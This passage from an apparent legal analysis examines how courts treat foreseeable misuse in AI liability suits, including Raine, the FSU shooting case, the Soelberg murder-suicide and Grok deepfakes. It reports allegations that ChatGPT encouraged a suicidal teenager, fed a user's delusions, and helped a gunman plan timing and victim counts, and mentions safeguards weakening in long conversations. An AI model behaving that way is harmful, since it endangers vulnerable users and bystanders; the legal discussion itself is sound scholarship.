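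### What a breach of the terms can still do

Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing." He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act," according to Claims Journal. This is a good reply to the complete defense, but it does not make the terms irrelevant.

OpenAI could cite the breach as comparative fault to reduce the damages. California law compares a minor's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience, so a jury would not hold Adam to an adult's standard. The Raines could also argue that his state of mind was the danger the safeguards were meant to address, so it would make little sense to reduce damages because of it. A jury might assign him some fault, but the argument would be uncomfortable for OpenAI to make at trial.

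Adam's persistence, which OpenAI calls a breach, could also support its causation argument that he would have found the information elsewhere. The Raines answer that they are suing over months of encouragement and isolation as well as information, and that a search engine would not have encouraged or isolated him.

The terms could also count as a warning, since OpenAI used them to tell users not to rely on ChatGPT's output alone and not to use ChatGPT for self-harm. But forbidding a use doesn't warn people about what the product may do, and the terms OpenAI cited included no warning that the safeguards might weaken in a long conversation. That omission is probably the most useful fact the Raines have for their failure-to-warn claim, because a parent who knew of the risk might have acted differently.

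The terms probably did not bind Adam as a contract. Under California's Family Code, a minor can cancel most contracts before turning eighteen or within a reasonable time afterwards, and if the minor dies in that period, the heirs can cancel instead. In any case, his parents' wrongful death claim is their own, and they did not accept the terms. In *Greenman*, California's supreme court refused to let manufacturers define the scope of their own responsibility for defective products. OpenAI could still show the terms to a jury as evidence of what it told its users, even if the contract were cancelled.

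The parental consent rule is also a weak defense because Adam's use, though unauthorized if he had no consent, was still foreseeable. A company that markets an app to teenagers should expect some of them to skip a consent step. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general have since accused OpenAI of presenting its app as suitable for ages 12 or 13 and up.

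After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit how their children use ChatGPT and receive an alert if a child may be in distress. California bars plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence, but has allowed them as evidence in strict liability claims since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The Raines could therefore cite the controls to show that a safer design was practical.

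### From one case to 33

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raines' suit with 11 others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the move. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. Murphy stayed all 12 cases until a trial judge took over the group, so nobody could file discovery motions or continue challenging the pleadings.

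The plaintiffs who asked for coordination expected OpenAI to raise the same defenses in every case. They argued that separate courts might rule inconsistently because appeals courts had decided so little about chatbots. One judge's ruling on an issue such as whether ChatGPT has "left" OpenAI's possession could now affect all the cases, but the evidence of misuse will still differ from user to user. One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations unprompted. No jailbreak has come to light, and if that account is accurate, OpenAI has no earlier risk factors to cite.

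Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the coordinated cases. In August 2026 he appointed four co-lead counsel for the plaintiffs, a liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The coordinated cases had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The attorneys general are suing separately in their own states' courts. Bernard and Hendrix note that some of the attorneys general's complaints also describe ChatGPT's guardrails as easy to get around.

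According to Focal News, OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims would fail and the Raines would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Foreseeability would still matter, because OpenAI could argue under negligence law that Adam's conduct was a superseding cause.

A jury trial in *Raine* once seemed likely in 2026, but neither a trial nor a ruling on the misuse defense had been reported by early December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

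## 2026: the dispute over whether misuse is foreseeable

While *Raine* was pending, scholars and other litigants argued over what "foreseeable" should mean for AI. They disagreed about how precisely a developer must foresee a misuse, whether the results of its own testing and monitoring should count against it, and whether it always has a duty to prevent a harm it can foresee.

### How precisely a developer must foresee misuse

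The law does not require anyone to foresee a stranger's crime in detail, which nobody can do. But almost any harm becomes foreseeable if a court describes it broadly enough. For example, a company with hundreds of millions of users knows that some of them will commit crimes.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan argues that misuse is harder to anticipate for general-purpose models. The developer of a model that only drives cars has to anticipate misuse in one field, while a chatbot's developer would have to anticipate it in almost every field and would struggle to insure against it. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks virtually no court would hold the developer liable simply for releasing the model.

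The developer in this example could have predicted that some students would turn to crime, but could have prevented it only by teaching nobody. If a student asks how to break into a particular person's wallet, however, the developer can act on that request. A court could therefore ask whether the developer could foresee the misuse in enough detail to take a reasonable precaution against it.

Ramakrishnan takes a similar view of alteration. In another of his examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Every developer knows that some customers are careless, but he would not hold the original developer liable unless it had some reason to suspect this university. That is convincing if the university trained the model on bad data, but less so if fine-tuning weakened a safeguard in a way that the developer knew about and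 the university did not. He is unsure what should happen when someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and reposts it, because liability might make open release too expensive.

### What a developer learns from testing

Testing and monitoring can produce the best evidence that a company foresaw misuse. Tests may show before release that a model will help with a certain kind of crime, and monitoring may later show that a particular user is planning one.

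If plaintiffs can use this evidence, developers may prefer not to collect it, a problem Ramakrishnan takes seriously. A company that studies its product's risks may help plaintiffs prove that the product injured them and that the company knew it was dangerous. Proof of knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. He sees a related problem with open weights. A provider that hosts a model can keep logs, which a cyberattack victim could use to show that the attacker used that model. Once the weights are public, there may be no logs, so the riskier kind of release can be harder to sue over.

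The law partly addresses this problem, because a developer is also responsible for what it should have known, and careful testing is evidence of reasonable care. In its answer in *Raine*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI said GPT-4o had passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health."

This answer works only if someone outside the company can say what it should have found. With the newest models, the developer may be the only one with enough access and expertise to do that. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule solves the problem. Even under strict liability, proof that a company knew of a danger would tend to increase the damages. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harms and disclose them, or fail to hire independent evaluators. He doubts this would be enough, and wants regulators to require the investigation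 and have independent experts check it.

Requiring companies to test their models is a better solution than keeping test results out of court, because a company that must test cannot avoid liability by staying ignorant. Excluding the results would protect a company that found a serious danger and released the model anyway. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go part of the way by requiring frontier developers to disclose their precautions against some catastrophic misuses.

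### Foreseeable harm without a duty

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, and a judge can rule that there was none even if the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan cites *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer had no duty to keep its workers from infecting their households with COVID-19. The infections were foreseeable, but the court thought such a duty would burden employers and society too heavily. Courts have also ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driver's licenses.

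Florida's supreme court did find a duty in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), holding that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A general-purpose chatbot is more like a car than anthrax, but its provider can see far more of what the customer does than a car dealer can.

An early chatbot ruling also favored a duty. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her fourteen-year-old's suicide. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing their chatbot app and were in a position to control it, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026). She was deciding only whether the mother's allegations were sufficient, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before the allegations were tested at trial.

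Rinkerman, a lawyer affiliated with George Mason University, considers it an open question whether chatbot providers must also identify likely misuse and users with bad motives. He does not argue for such a duty. It would need limits, because reading everyone's conversations intrudes on their privacy and some people who ask about murder are writing novels.

Ramakrishnan offers a narrower version. Courts might let few of these claims reach a jury, but he would not rule out a claim that readily available monitoring would have caught strong signs of a user's distress. Several developers already have such monitoring, which makes it harder for the others to call it impractical. He would bring these claims in negligence because product liability focuses on design, and the model may have no defect if an employee ignores an alert about a dangerous user.

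### Careless users and malicious ones

When judges decide whether to impose a duty, they also consider who should bear the cost. There is an economic argument for holding makers liable for most misuse, whether or not they could have foreseen the particular case. Some users will always misuse a product, whatever the instructions say, and people who do enormous harm can rarely pay for it. The maker can improve the design for everyone at once, or add the expected damages to the price like an insurance premium.

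The opposing view, that users are responsible for their own acts, is most persuasive when the user means harm. A better design can protect millions of careless people from the same mistake, but a criminal will look for a way around it. He could prevent the harm simply by not committing the crime.

Ramakrishnan adds that a developer receives only part of the benefit its model brings to society, so it would be too cautious if it had to pay for all the harm. For example, if it were liable whenever someone used information about a medicine to hurt themselves, it might make the model refuse ordinary questions about safe doses. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, would have governments subsidize beneficial AI instead. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to make the model refuse those questions.

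Treating the maker as an insurer also fails for the largest harms. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had taken reasonable care.

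These are good arguments against making developers pay for all misuse. They do not excuse a developer that ignored a cheap and specific precaution, and the argument about malicious users hardly applies to a suicidal teenager.

### Victims who never used the product

OpenAI's defense in *Raine* relies on its terms of use and on the user's conduct. Neither helps much when the victim is a bystander, who accepted no terms and did nothing wrong. The developer then has to argue that it owed the bystander no duty, or that the user's act was a superseding cause.

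Tiru Chabba died in the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in a Florida federal court in May 2026. In her complaint, as Rinkerman describes it, Joshi alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs, explained how to use them, and told him when the campus would be busiest and how many victims would attract national news coverage. She says that months of such conversations would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning an attack.

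In September, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting. It argued that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

If OpenAI means only that none of its employees knew of the plan, this does not rebut Joshi's claim that ChatGPT should have recognized the danger and alerted a person. OpenAI's argument is stronger if the alarming questions were scattered among months of ordinary ones. It has a stronger argument about warnings, because a label on ChatGPT would not have helped Chabba. Only a report to the police or the university might have, and a duty to report customers goes much further than a duty to put a label on a meat grinder.

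Joshi also pleads negligent entrustment, which makes people liable for handing a dangerous object to someone unfit to have it, such as a child. She says OpenAI knew or should have known that Ikner was violating its usage policies, and that it could have suspended his account. Her claim thus relies on the same policies that OpenAI cites in its defense in *Raine*. The theory suits hosted models because the provider can withdraw access at any time, but Joshi would still have to show what OpenAI knew or should have known about Ikner.

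Under a section of the Restatement (Second) that Ramakrishnan cites, a crime, even a deliberate murder, is not a superseding cause if the defendant's conduct was negligent precisely because it risked that kind of crime. If OpenAI had a duty to avoid helping people plan shootings, it could not use the shooting as an excuse for breaching that duty.

Causation may be as difficult to establish as duty. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a short analysis for a University of Minnesota law journal, Ayanian expects negligence and wrongful-death claims of this kind to depend on causation. Ikner had already obtained guns, and OpenAI can argue that he would have attacked anyway. Joshi's allegation that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions may therefore matter more than the facts it gave him. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often accept weaker proof of causation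 when the evidence of negligence is strong.

Bystanders face another obstacle if a court judges a design by what its users expect. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which arose from the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertilizer maker because the plaintiff could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that the injured person's reasonable expectations should count. He is surely right, since a chatbot that accurately answers a gunman's questions does what its user expects.

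### The Soelberg and Grok suits

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. Both estates blame ChatGPT, which they say fed his delusions for months, including a belief that his mother was targeting him. Her estate sued in California state court and his in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the federal case in favor of the state one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Seeborg did not decide whether either death was foreseeable.

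Seeborg remarked that the danger Soelberg posed to himself "may not be the same risk" as the danger he posed to his mother. If so, evidence about suicidal users, such as OpenAI's 0.15% estimate, would help his estate more than hers. Her estate could answer that the risk was that a chatbot would confirm a user's delusions, and that a man who thinks his mother is plotting against him may attack her. This description of the risk seems better, because a chatbot that challenged the delusion might have prevented both deaths.

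Ramakrishnan would make such cases easier to bring. If a model confirms a user's plainly psychotic beliefs, he would let a jury infer the developer's negligence from the model's behavior alone. The plaintiff would not need an expert to explain what was wrong with the developer's testing, but would still have to prove causation.

Women are suing Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, over sexual deepfakes of them that its model Grok generated. A California federal judge declined to pause the proposed class action or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither request concerned foreseeability. xAI would have trouble calling this misuse unforeseeable, at least after January 2026, when California's attorney general announced an investigation into sexual images of women and children made with Grok.

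The design issue is harder because, as Ramakrishnan points out, training a model to refuse pornographic requests protects people who never consented to appear in the images but also prevents some lawful use. A jury that considered only what users want would give too little weight to protecting those people.

### The states' complaints

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The complaints cite whistleblowers and other insiders to show that OpenAI should have known of the dangers.

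Misuse is a weaker defense to this accusation, because a state that proves OpenAI misled the public about its guardrails may not have to show that anyone could foresee a particular user's conduct. Any evidence the states produce that some guardrails are easy to circumvent could also help injured people who sue, since it would make a jailbreak look much less extraordinary.

### What AB 316 removes

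A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense to civil liability. They can still dispute foreseeability and causation, and ask a jury to assign part of the fault to someone else. The misuse defense therefore survives, because it blames the user. In the Soelberg cases, OpenAI could argue that it had no reason to expect a murder, but it could not avoid liability by arguing that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions on its own.

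The difference may be hard to see when a developer says its model did something unexpected. The developer can present evidence that the behavior never appeared in testing, because that is relevant to foreseeability, but cannot argue that the model's independence relieves it of liability. The ban may change little in practice. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. In each case he found, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions.
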